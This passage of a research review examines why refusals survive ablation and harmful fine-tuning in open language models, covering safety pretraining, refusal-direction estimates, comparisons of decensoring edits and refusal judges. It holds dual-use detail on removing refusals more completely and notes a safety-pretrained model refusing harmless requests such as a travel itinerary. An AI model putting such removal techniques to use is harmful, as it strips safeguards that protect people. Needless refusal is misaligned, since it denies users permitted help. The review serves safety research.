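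By contrast, ablation hardly worked on the LLaMA 1 base model, which may therefore refuse by some other mechanism. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, deleting the direction found in its own activations removed refusals, but deleting the one found in the base model did not. Fine-tuning had apparently given Vicuna a new mechanism for refusing without preserving the base model's.

Harmful fine-tuning also seems to remove the base model's own tendency to refuse. If it only undid post-training, the model should refuse about as often as its base model. Lermen and colleagues' altered Llama 2 70B refused 0.6% of harmful requests, while the base models tested by Kissane and colleagues refused 48%. The models and prompts differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Training on examples of compliance probably makes a model more compliant than its base model.

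If leftover refusals come from pretraining, they should depend more on the original model than on how someone altered it, and this pattern appears in the surveys of shared models. In Sokhansanj's survey, the altered Llama models were among the least compliant regardless of method. But Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from a Llama model, so whatever Llama's pretraining contributed was not hard to remove.

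### Building safety into pretraining

Developers could try to make pretraining contribute more to refusal. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) set out a five-step recipe for this and used it to train models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens.

1. **Scoring.** A language model from OpenAI rated a sample of web documents for harmfulness, from 0 (safe) to 5. The team trained a small classifier on these ratings, then scored the pretraining data with both the classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used the higher of the two scores, so as to miss as little harmful text as possible.
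2. **Rewriting.** Another model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks or the history of their subject. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.
3. **Refusals.** Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and gives a reason. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, such as student and teacher.
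4. **Moral education.** The team then turned these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong, so that the lesson wouldn't appear only in conversations.
5. **Tagging.** They inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, at about 5% of positions, so that the model would learn to expect the marker near such text. When the model later writes an answer, a search method called SafeBeam can compare possible continuations and discard the half that are most likely to lead to the marker.

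The refusal dialogues are meant to train the model to refuse, while the rewriting and tagging mainly teach it what counts as harmful. SafeBeam works only if the person running the model chooses to use it, so it offers no protection against someone who has downloaded the weights.

To test the models before post-training, Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into unfinished texts for the models to complete. An ordinary base model completed 44% of them harmfully, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After the same post-training, which included refusals, both models almost never did so, but the safety-pretrained model kept more of its safety when later fine-tuned on mathematics.

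Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. However, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Safe Data* that the released model refused to write a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate, and refused to help advertise nappies. Some of the model's safety may therefore come from a general readiness to refuse.

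A follow-up suggests that a model's ability to recognize harmful text and its disposition to answer safely benefit from different training schedules. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size, introducing the rewritten text, refusals and tags either from the start or after 20% or 60% of pretraining on safe text only. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout. A probe separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had the interventions from the start, especially when these included tags. But with ordinary decoding, the models that started at 20% or 60% gave the fewest harmful answers, and the 20% model stayed safest after fine-tuning on mathematics. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

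Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety training can affect it deeply. They point out that a later start also means less safety data in total, but more data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone doesn't explain the results. Their error bars for harmful answers come from repeated sampling, so they don't show how much the ranking would change if someone pretrained the models again.

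### Safety-pretrained models under ablation

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether safety pretraining helps refusals survive decensoring. It covers six of the models that Maini and colleagues released, each with a different part of the recipe, and four other open models: the ordinary SmolLM2 1.7B, GLM-4 9B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with and without ablation. GPT-5 labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels correlated at about 0.98 with human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 answers.

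| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts after ablation |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe and rewritten text | Fell considerably, from the highest starting point |
| Safe and rewritten text, with tags | Changed little |
| Safe and rewritten text, with refusals | Fell less than without the refusals |
| Full recipe | Changed least of the six |
| SmolLM2 | Fell sharply |
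| GLM-4 | Fell |
| Llama 3.3 | Fell more than GLM-4 |
| Qwen3 | Did not fall |

Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout, so the full-recipe model wasn't refusing everything. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the safety signal through the model's activations, where deleting one direction can't remove it. However, they didn't measure how widely the signal was spread. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of the six models had refusals as its only safety data, and adding refusals to rewritten text made a model more resistant.

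The model pretrained on rewritten text and tags resisted ablation well, even though it had seen no specially written refusals in pretraining. Like the other five models, it had learned to refuse in post-training. Tags may have helped by giving that training a clearer concept of harm, which would fit Sam and colleagues' finding that tags make harmful text easier for a probe to detect. If tags did help in this way, better concepts can make refusal harder to remove even when pretraining supplies little of the disposition to refuse.

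There are several reasons not to lean on this study too heavily. With 50 harmful prompts per model, small differences mean little. Suppose that one edited model refused 45 of them and another refused 40. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points, against a difference of 10. (It would be somewhat smaller if both models tended to fail on the same prompts.) Agnihotri and colleagues report no error bars and give the cost as their reason. All the safety-pretrained models also have 1.7 billion parameters, and the file name of the full-recipe model indicates a different post-training mixture from the other five. Its advantage might therefore come partly from post-training.

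A more serious problem is how Agnihotri and colleagues estimated the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Agnihotri and colleagues instead describe subtracting from each activation the average of its own class, harmful or harmless. They then pool the results and take the first principal component, the direction along which they vary most.

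Subtracting each class's own average before finding the first principal component can give the wrong direction. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (4, 3) and (4, −3), and two harmless ones have (0, 3) and (0, −3). The class averages are (4, 0) and (0, 0), so the usual method gives a direction along the first coordinate, where the classes differ. Subtracting each class's own average instead turns the activations into (0, 3) and (0, −3) for both classes. These vary only along the second coordinate, so the first principal component lies along it. Deleting that direction leaves the difference between harmful and harmless prompts intact.

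The edit removed many refusals from several models, so the direction must have overlapped with something that refusal depended on. If the description is accurate, the amount of overlap could vary between models for reasons unrelated to how robust each model's refusals were. The full-recipe model may have kept its refusals because its pretraining made them robust, or because the edit missed what they depended on.

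The same doubt applies to Qwen3, which lost nothing. But Winninger and Hadetskyi and colleagues, using other estimates, also found Qwen3 14B unusually resistant to the deletion of a single direction, so the result is probably not just an artefact. The result means that a model can resist ablation without this pretraining recipe, so resistance alone doesn't show that refusal rests on pretraining. A better test would be to apply Arditi and colleagues' method to the same six models, with several hundred prompts and identical post-training.

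### Safety judgements inside the training text

Li and colleagues tried to teach a model during pretraining to stop when text becomes unsafe. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and, after each one, inserted a short judgement from a small safety classifier of whether the segment was safe. If it was unsafe, they also named the kind of harm and ended the text there. They call this method safety reflection and used it to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

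On Maini and colleagues' unfinished harmful texts, a base model with safety reflection gave harmful completions 2.92% of the time, compared with 9.89% for an ordinary base model. A variant that also had a short hint about what came next in the text reached 1.01%. (Maini and colleagues measured 44% for their own ordinary base model, so figures from the two studies aren't comparable.) In many of the successes, the model may have stopped partway, which is safe but not quite refusal.

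Li and colleagues then tested whether the behavior lasted through post-training. They gave each model the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and measured how often it continued with harmful content.

| Reflection in pretraining | Reflection in post-training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

With ordinary post-training, reflection in pretraining gave no protection. The disposition was plainly present in the base model but had stopped working by the time the model became an assistant. When post-training also used reflection, having practised it in pretraining cut harmful answers by more than half. It also helped the model recognise harm. The model caught 91% of unsafe answers in a classification test, against 80% for the model that learned reflection only in post-training. Pretraining seems to have supplied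 an ability that did little unless post-training built on it.

The advantage might shrink in larger models. Li and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Those that learned reflection only in post-training improved quickly at recognising harm as model size increased, but they still hadn't caught up at 4 billion.

Safety text near the end of pretraining had a similar delayed benefit in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. Li and colleagues also describe *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026), in which adding more text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the model misbehave less.

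Models still need to be taught to avoid harmful answers even when harmful text is kept out of pretraining. Li and colleagues showed this using invented drugs and effects, where asking what a drug does was harmless but asking which drug would cause a dangerous effect was harmful. They removed every pretraining text that answered the harmful kind of question, then used post-training to teach the model to refuse such questions. When they supplied the start of an answer, the model still gave the harmful fact up to 30.6% of the time, because it could work backwards from the harmless statements. Adding safety reflection reduced this to 7.6%. Removing every mention of dangerous effects also worked, but it cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

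Li and colleagues did test tampering, but mainly on the assumption that a company keeps its model private and lets customers fine-tune it through a service. The company can mix a few of its own safety examples into the customer's data and make every answer begin with a safety judgement. With these safeguards, the model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, as when someone downloads the weights, the rate was 79.5%. Even fine-tuning on mathematics raised the rate from zero to 20.75%. The researchers state that the method fails for open models.

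They didn't try ablation, where the outcome is harder to predict. A model might still write its safety judgement after the refusal direction is deleted, and if it labelled a request unsafe, it might still refuse to answer. If it did, pretraining and post-training together would have created a second way to decline that doesn't depend on the refusal direction.

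## The view that the residue is an unfinished removal or a measuring error

Sceptics suspect that most refusals remaining after ablation occur because the edit was incomplete or are other answers that the judge mistook for refusals. A second way to decline would also explain why some refusals survive, but either error could occur in a model with only one. If the sceptics are right, surviving refusals are mainly evidence about the edit and the judge, and we can learn little from them about where a model holds its safety behaviour.

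### What a poor estimate leaves behind

Suppose that a model has one true refusal direction, r, and that the direction estimated from sample prompts, e, differs from it by an angle θ. Both have length 1. A request with a refusal signal of strength s has the activation s·r, and deleting e from it leaves

h' = s·r − (s cos θ)·e.

The strength that remains along the true direction is

h'·r = s − s cos²θ = s sin²θ.

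An error of 10° therefore leaves 3% of the signal, 20° leaves 12%, 30° leaves 25% and 45° leaves half.

Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the signal is above 1, and that the estimate is off by 20°. A request with a starting signal of 4 keeps 0.47, so the model answers it. A request with a starting signal of 12 keeps 1.4, so the model still refuses. The edited model refuses some harmful requests and answers others, as the toy model with two signals did.

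A follow-up experiment could add to the confusion by finding two perpendicular directions that both affect refusal in a model with a single mechanism. The leftover activation is perpendicular to the deleted estimate, because h'·e = s cos θ − s cos θ = 0, so a search for a refusal direction in the edited model will find one at right angles to the first. Deleting this second direction as well stops every refusal, because the true direction lies in the plane of the two. Winninger's additional directions in Qwen3 might have arisen in this way.

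The two explanations predict that different refusals will survive. If the only problem is a poor estimate, the edit leaves every request with the same share of its signal, so the model should still refuse the requests that had the strongest signal before the edit. If there are two mechanisms, the model could refuse a request with a weak main signal while answering one with a strong main signal.

Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, but researchers can compare estimates. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared the usual estimate with one based on how post-training changed the activations for harmful and control prompts. The cosine between the two, averaged over layers, was 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B. If the second estimate were exactly right, deleting the first would leave roughly 26%, 40% and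 75% of the signal in these models.

Those figures probably exaggerate the error, because the second estimate may be the worse one and people who ablate a model choose a layer where the edit works well. In Qwen, the cosine reached 0.80 at the best layer, and Winninger got harmful answers to most requests from the same model by deleting a single direction. But two reasonable estimates can still differ by more than 20°.

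### Five pairs of models

The developer of a newer kind of edit had reported that deleting a direction increasingly fails on recent models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on an older and a newer release from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small), all with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and on a smaller pair of Qwen models with 7 and 4 billion.

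Young used two families of edits. Direction-based edits delete one or a few estimated directions. The optimisation-based edit adjusts weights until harmful requests produce internal outputs similar to those of harmless requests, without estimating a direction. An automated search tuned every edit with the same nominal budget and the same limit on how much the edit could change the start of the model's answers to harmless prompts. Young then gave each edited model 972 held-out harmful prompts and used the WildGuard classifier to label the refusals.

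Residual refusal ranged from 0.6% to 90.1%, and both extremes came from Gemma 4 31B. The unedited model refused 89.3% of the prompts. The optimisation-based edit cut this to 0.6%, while one of the direction-based edits failed and left it at 90.1%. Someone who had tried only the failed edit might have concluded that Gemma 4's refusals were exceptionally robust.

The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's for each pair, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three edits, or four for the smaller pair.

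| Pair | Unaltered models | After direction-based edits | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Smaller Qwen pair | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models were not consistently harder to decensor than older ones. The clearest increase in remaining refusals was in OLMo, where the direction-based edits left refusal rates of 42% to 68% in the newer model and 4% to 34% in the older one. But the optimisation-based edit left rates of 11% in the newer OLMo and 13% in the older.

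This shows that a different edit can remove most of the refusals left by the direction-based edits. It's still unclear how many mechanisms the newer OLMo has, because the optimisation-based edit can change the weights along many more dimensions and might have removed one mechanism completely or several at once.

### What else differed between the models

A newer model may keep more refusals only because it had more to begin with. The newer Mistral Small refused 74% of the prompts before editing and the older one 56%, but afterwards they refused about equally often, so the edits removed more refusals from the newer model. Young also calculated the share of each model's original refusals that remained after editing. With direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 percentage points higher in the newer OLMo than in the older one. In the other pairs, the difference was too small to distinguish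 from chance.

Young's earlier study, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), reported that eight models edited with the same tool still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful prompts. Zephyr 7B refused the fewest, which Young linked to its training with DPO alone. But the study gives no refusal rates for the unaltered models, and Zephyr may have refused few harmful prompts even before it was edited, because its developers had deliberately removed safety-related content from its training data.

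The source of the prompts also matters. In the 2026 study, 772 prompts came from four public benchmarks, and 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection Young had compiled. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public prompts. The overall difference of +4.7 points averages these opposite results. Developers may also have trained newer models on the public benchmarks, which would raise their refusal rates on those prompts without making refusal harder to remove in general.

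A model's architecture can also let refusals survive. The Gemma and OLMo models normalise the output of each attention or MLP component before adding it to the residual stream. This step rescales the whole output and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. A direction-based edit removes the refusal direction before this step, and the multiplication can then restore some of it.

For example, take again the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8) and the edited vector (8, −6), which has no component along r. If the learned factors are 1 and 0.5, this output becomes (8, −3), and its component along r is 4.8 − 2.4 = 2.4. (The overall rescaling changes the size of this component but doesn't remove it.)

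When Young corrected one direction-based edit for this effect, refusal fell by between 3.1 and 19.9 points in all four Gemma and OLMo models. The largest fall was in Gemma 4, whose average score on tests of general ability also dropped by 21.4 points, so the corrected edit may have worked partly by doing more damage to the model. The correction made little difference to the gap between the two OLMo releases, which went from 61.4 to 57.0 points for that edit. Both releases normalise their outputs in this way, which weakens direction-based edits on both.

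Chance also affects how much refusal remains, because the automated search starts from random choices and produces a different edited model each time it runs. Young repeated all ten edits of the smaller Qwen pair with a second random seed. Residual refusal changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. With the first seed, the optimisation-based edit left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one, but that difference vanished with the second seed.

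These repeated runs make it possible to estimate how large a difference should be before it counts as evidence. If d is the change between two runs of the same edit, and there are n = 10 edits, the standard deviation of a single run is

σ = √(Σd² / 2n) ≈ 9.2 points.

The sum is divided by 2n because both runs vary. A difference between two separately edited models also includes variation from both runs, so its standard deviation is √2 × 9.2, or about 13 points. By the usual rule of two standard deviations, the difference should exceed about 26 points to count as more than run-to-run variation.

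Only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the four larger pairs pass that test. If run-to-run variation instead shrinks as refusal approaches 0% or 100%, only one passes, for one of the direction-based edits in OLMo. The ten repeated edits can't show which assumption is better, and they come from models much smaller than those in the main comparison. Young (2025) ran each edit only once, so a gap such as 16 versus 25 refusals per 100 between two models could easily be chance.

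### Why the residue is an upper bound

Some people had already removed more refusal than Young did. He tested eight publicly shared models made from five of the originals he used, and four of them refused fewer prompts than his best version of the same original. A public version of the newer Qwen refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for his best version. For the newer OLMo, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%.

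The four public models exceeded Young's soft limit on change, measured by how they scored the original models' answers to harmless prompts. But their average scores on general ability tests stayed within one point of the originals'. Most of the refusals that Young's edits left in those two models were therefore not tied to abilities people would want to keep, or at least not to those he tested.

A residual refusal rate is thus an upper bound on what would survive a better attempt at removal. Young's rates depend on a search budget and on a limit that others need not follow. The 0.7% for OLMo is close to the 0.6% that Lermen and colleagues reached by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, although they also used different prompts.

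But the bound applies only to similar test conditions. Young switched reasoning off, and reasoning can help a model refuse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed a reasoning model's activations away from refusal and measured how often it complied with requests it had refused. With a direction taken from the end of the user's request, compliance reached at most 39% when they left the model's original chain of thought in place, but 70% when they removed it, so the original reasoning had evidently supported the refusals. With a direction taken from the end of the reasoning, compliance reached at most 43% with the chain of thought in place.

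A decensored model would normally write new reasoning after the edit, and that reasoning could make either refusal or compliance more likely. The residue Young measured might therefore be larger or smaller with reasoning switched on.

### When the judge is wrong

The surveys of shared models already gave reasons to distrust searches for stock phrases. Young measured how much less reliable these searches become after editing, using Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects the agreement between two judges for chance. Let p be the share of responses on which they agree. Let c be the share on which they would agree if each kept its own refusal rate but assigned the labels at random. Then

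κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

The value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For comparison, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports 0.88 for two language-model judges that labelled refusals in English and five Indian languages.

On the ten unaltered models in Young's study, the phrase search labelled 82.8% of responses as refusals and WildGuard labelled 80.2%. The two methods agreed on 91.7% of responses. Agreement by chance would be 0.828 × 0.802 + 0.172 × 0.198, or 69.8%, so κ was (0.917 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698) ≈ 0.73. On the 32 edited models from the larger pairs, they agreed on 71.8% of responses, compared with 52.8% by chance, and κ fell to 0.40.

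The phrase search counted more refusals than WildGuard in these edited models, 42.0% against 32.3%, mainly because it matched disclaimers that came late in long answers. In the eight public models, the rates were 22.9% and 6.4%. Searching only the start of each answer brought the averages close together, but the two methods still differed by 7 points on a typical model, and neither was consistently higher.

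Young's 2025 study used a phrase search for its main results, which is another reason to doubt its range of 2 to 54 refusals per 100. He checked the search on 900 responses from six edited models, using a classifier that separates refusals from answers with disclaimers. The phrase search counted 27.8% of the responses as refusals, and the classifier counted 4.3%. Of the about 250 responses that contained a listed phrase, the classifier counted only 28 as refusals, and it found another 11 that the search had missed.

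Dropping general words such as "illegal" and "unethical" from the list lowered the phrase count to 3.2%, close to the classifier's total. But the shorter list caught only about 11 of the 39 refusals. The totals were close because the list also matched enough non-refusals to offset most of the refusals it missed.

The choice of judge even reversed part of the ranking. Of the six models, edited Qwen2.5 7B refused the most according to the phrase search (50%) and the least according to the classifier (0%), so the resistance suggested by the phrase search may not exist.

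Phrase searches can also miss refusals. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a phrase search agreed with human experts on 62% of 100 responses, while GPT-4 agreed on 92%. The phrase search counted 53% of failed jailbreaks as successes, perhaps because many of those responses declined or went off topic without using a listed phrase. *Refusal Steering* (2025) points out that newer models may avoid a question by giving a slanted account of it, which a search for apologies won't detect.

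Language-model judges also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight of them the same 900 responses and the same instructions. The share they classed as something other than a refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%. The responses came from an ordinary model under jailbreak attack, not a decensored one, but part of the disagreement was about deflection, which decensored models also produce. A model deflects when, for example, a user asks how to steal card data and it explains how to protect the data. Counting such answers as evasions instead of refusals raised one judge's share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

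A judge can be useless despite high overall agreement. On another set of 900 responses, one judge in Bin Safi's study never used the label for compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time because most responses were plain refusals. Similarly, if a thoroughly decensored model refuses 1% of requests, a judge that never detects a refusal will still label 99% of the responses correctly.

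Researchers usually validate automatic judges on ordinary answers, but attacked or edited models may write differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses, most of them to jailbreaks, and found that four automatic judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. The researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the easy cases, so accuracy over all responses would be higher.

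A stronger judge model doesn't necessarily fix the measuring error. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that evaluation methods using the same judge model differed widely in how well they agreed with people.

Judging refusal is probably easier than judging harm. Two people labelled 200 answers for Agnihotri and colleagues, including answers from edited models, and agreed on 195 of them, although the answers covered only ten prompts. An answer that does not refuse is also not necessarily harmful. In Young's larger pairs, a classifier from HarmBench rated 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful, while WildGuard rated 55.8% as harmful.

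Counting every harmless response as a refusal can inflate the residue considerably. WildGuard classified about 32% of the responses as refusals. HarmBench's classifier judged 75.1% of the other 67.7% harmful, or about 51% of all responses, while WildGuard judged 38% of all responses harmful. Counting the rest as refusals would therefore give a residue of 49% or 62%. Some of the harmless responses may also have been cut off before the harmful part, since about two-thirds of the non-refusals across all the edited models reached the length limit.

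Young's refusal rates still depend on WildGuard, which nobody has checked against human labels on edited models. A second language-model judge agreed closely with it (κ = 0.82), but both could make the same mistakes. For each pair, he suggests having people label about 100 of the responses on which the judges disagree. If one judge were wrong in about 10% of those cases, 100 labels would be enough to estimate its error rate there to within 6 percentage points.

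### What these errors don't explain

Some differences between models persist when the prompts, judge and edit change. The two OLMo releases refused almost equally often before editing (83.2% and 84.1%), but all three direction-based edits left the newer one refusing more often, by 14.4 to 61.4 points. The gap averaged 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 on the code requests, where the edits had removed nearly all refusals in many models, leaving less room for a difference.

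The second judge also found a large difference between the two, of 32.3 points. This check matters because WildGuard might classify OLMo's answers differently from those of other models. The Allen Institute for AI developed both WildGuard and OLMo, and the post-training data of both OLMo releases include about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's dataset.

The average increase in OLMo was the only raw difference that stood out from run-to-run variation under both of Young's assumptions. But it comes from one run of each edit, and it would not stand out if the variation were at the high end of his estimate. Repeating the OLMo edits with other seeds would be an easy way to check.

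Qwen3 14B is another case that one team's errors can't easily explain, because three separate teams found it hard to decensor by deleting one direction.

Sceptics should therefore accept that some models resist direction-based edits more than others. An unfinished removal doesn't fully explain why the same edits, tuned in the same way, remove refusal completely in one model and not in another. But this resistance doesn't require a second mechanism. The newer OLMo might have a single refusal direction that is harder to estimate, which would make θ larger. It might also have been trained on refusals with more varied openings, which Labunets found can weaken ablation. Young didn't measure θ or the variety of openings in the training refusals.

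A residue close to zero also does not show that a model has only one refusal mechanism, since a thorough edit could disable several. The 0.7% in the public version of OLMo supports the sceptics' claim that little refusal has to survive, but it does not explain why the direction-based edits left so much more. Measuring the refusal signal for each prompt in the unaltered model would be one way to find out. If the prompts that the direction-edited OLMo still refuses are mostly those with the strongest signal, a poor estimate of one direction would be enough to explain the remaining refusals. If it also refuses many prompts with a weak signal while answering others with a strong one, something besides that direction is probably involved.

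## Whether the model will not answer or cannot

A decensored model may also fail to help because it lacks the necessary knowledge. That could explain some of the harmless answers that Young's edited models gave without refusing.

The explanations for residual refusal first differ over such failures. If safety is a thin layer, a model without it should help as far as its knowledge allows. A model that lacks the necessary facts will fail however thoroughly people remove its refusals. Someone who thinks refusal depends on pretraining might count the remaining failures as support, but failures caused by missing knowledge would show only that pretraining limits what a decensored model can do. They would leave open whether pretraining also makes the model tend to refuse.

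Willingness and ability combine by multiplication:

share of requests fulfilled = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose one model attempts 30% of harmful requests and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while another attempts 90% and succeeds in 30%. Both fulfil 27%, and a judge that looks only for harmful content would rate both 73% safe. If someone removed every refusal and the success rate per attempt stayed the same, the first model would fulfil 90% of requests and the second 30%.

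### Code models that no longer refuse

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured both willingness and ability in three code-writing models from the Qwen2.5 family. They gave each model 70 safe programs and asked it to rewrite them with a specified security flaw, to produce training data for tools that detect such flaws. Automatic checkers looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers reviewed whatever the checkers flagged. After abliteration, no model refused more than 2% of the requests.

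| Model | Programs | Refused before | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Longer | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion parameters | Short | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion parameters | Longer | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion parameters | Short | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion parameters | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion parameters | Short | 100% | 0% | 97% |

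The largest model refused everything, so its answers did not show whether it could do the task. The 7-billion-parameter model attempted about 27% of the longer programs and succeeded on about 22% of the full set, so roughly 81% of its attempts worked. After abliteration it succeeded on 90% of the full set, which suggests that it had been just as able to write the programs it refused.

The smallest model hardly ever refused, and abliteration didn't help it. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code. Carleo and colleagues conclude that it understood the request but couldn't carry it out. That is probably right, though a judge could easily label the copied program a deflection. An equally difficult but harmless edit would be a useful control, because a model that failed at that too would clearly lack the ability.

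Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, scored refusals, attempts and correct work separately in three small Qwen2.5 models. On 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, the unaltered models refused 17% of the time and had an average score of 0.46 out of 1. Removing the refusals could have raised the average to at most 0.63, and only if every refused task went from a score of 0 to 1. Deleting the refusal direction raised the average to 0.50. Training on similar tasks raised it to 0.87, so more than half of that gain must have come from something other than fewer refusals.

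Some of the gain may come from the trained model's familiarity with the kind of answer the scoring rules rewarded. On four repairs that the researchers checked by running the code, the trained model completed two, while the unaltered and ablated models completed one each. Ablation hardly improved the models' ability, but it made them much more willing to comply, raising the average rate of unsafe compliance on ten misuse requests from 10% to 47%.

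If harmful fine-tuning leaves fewer failures than ablation, then, the reason may not be that it removed more refusal.

Removing refusal can also change the quality of answers a model was already willing to give. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared unaltered and abliterated versions of the same models on finding and repairing security flaws. In the diagnostic tasks, both versions usually gave a usable answer. The unaltered Gemma model was often better at classifying flaws when the prompt used neutral wording, but the abliterated version was better at early stages of repair. It produced a usable patch 67.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the unaltered model, and a patch that compiled 32.8% of the time, compared with 9.0%.

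Dividing the second figure by the first shows that 48% of the abliterated model's usable patches compiled, against 30% of the unaltered model's. So the two versions differed in the quality of their usable patches as well as in how often they produced them. It's hard to attribute the difference in quality to either willingness or ability, since the unaltered model may have held back without refusing and the edit may have had side effects. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a harder case, in which developers train a model to give flawed answers once someone removes its refusals, so that its failures would come from neither refusal nor ignorance.

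### Tests for missing knowledge

Removing refusal can't settle the question for a model that still fails to help afterwards. A tester can instead put the missing information in the prompt. A model that lacked a fact should now be able to use it, whereas a model disposed to refuse should still refuse. (A model that lacks a skill, like the smallest code model, might fail either way.)

Another test is to offer a fixed set of answers and see which one the model gives the highest probability, so that it has no opportunity to decline. Measuring how much further training the model needs before it succeeds also helps. A little training can bring out knowledge a model already has, but teaching it a new subject should take more data.

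### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

These tests are most informative on models whose developers know what they left out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by removing text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without. The final training stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructions and specialised material.

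Two filters screened the texts. The first, which needed less computing power, flagged any text containing at least two keywords from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checked the flagged texts and restored the harmless ones. Together, the filters used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

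The "strong" version of the procedure removed every document that the keyword filter flagged, 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final one. The "weak" version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it also used the classifier and removed 5.0%. The researchers trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining text so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

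O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with a public multiple-choice test that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological threats. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore excluded 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing.

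They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the other options. This made it harder to succeed by comparing answers, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed the models' general abilities. The weakly filtered model scored one point lower than the unfiltered one on a broad test of knowledge, and slightly higher on three other tests.

The gap in scores between the unfiltered and weakly filtered models probably reflects missing knowledge. The filter might also have removed examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the filtered model unfamiliar with the format, so the team trained both models on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both scores rose by only about two points. Refusal can't explain the gap either, because these models had no separate post-training and the test gave them no way to decline.

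### Missing knowledge compared with blocked knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a model to produce very different activations than before on harmful text, which is meant to disrupt how the model processes it. This safeguard has to block knowledge the model has already learned.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by further training the models on scientific text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Other safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps.

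| Test | Filtered models | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Below the unfiltered model | Slightly lower still |
| Each answer rated separately | About chance | Slightly above the filtered models |
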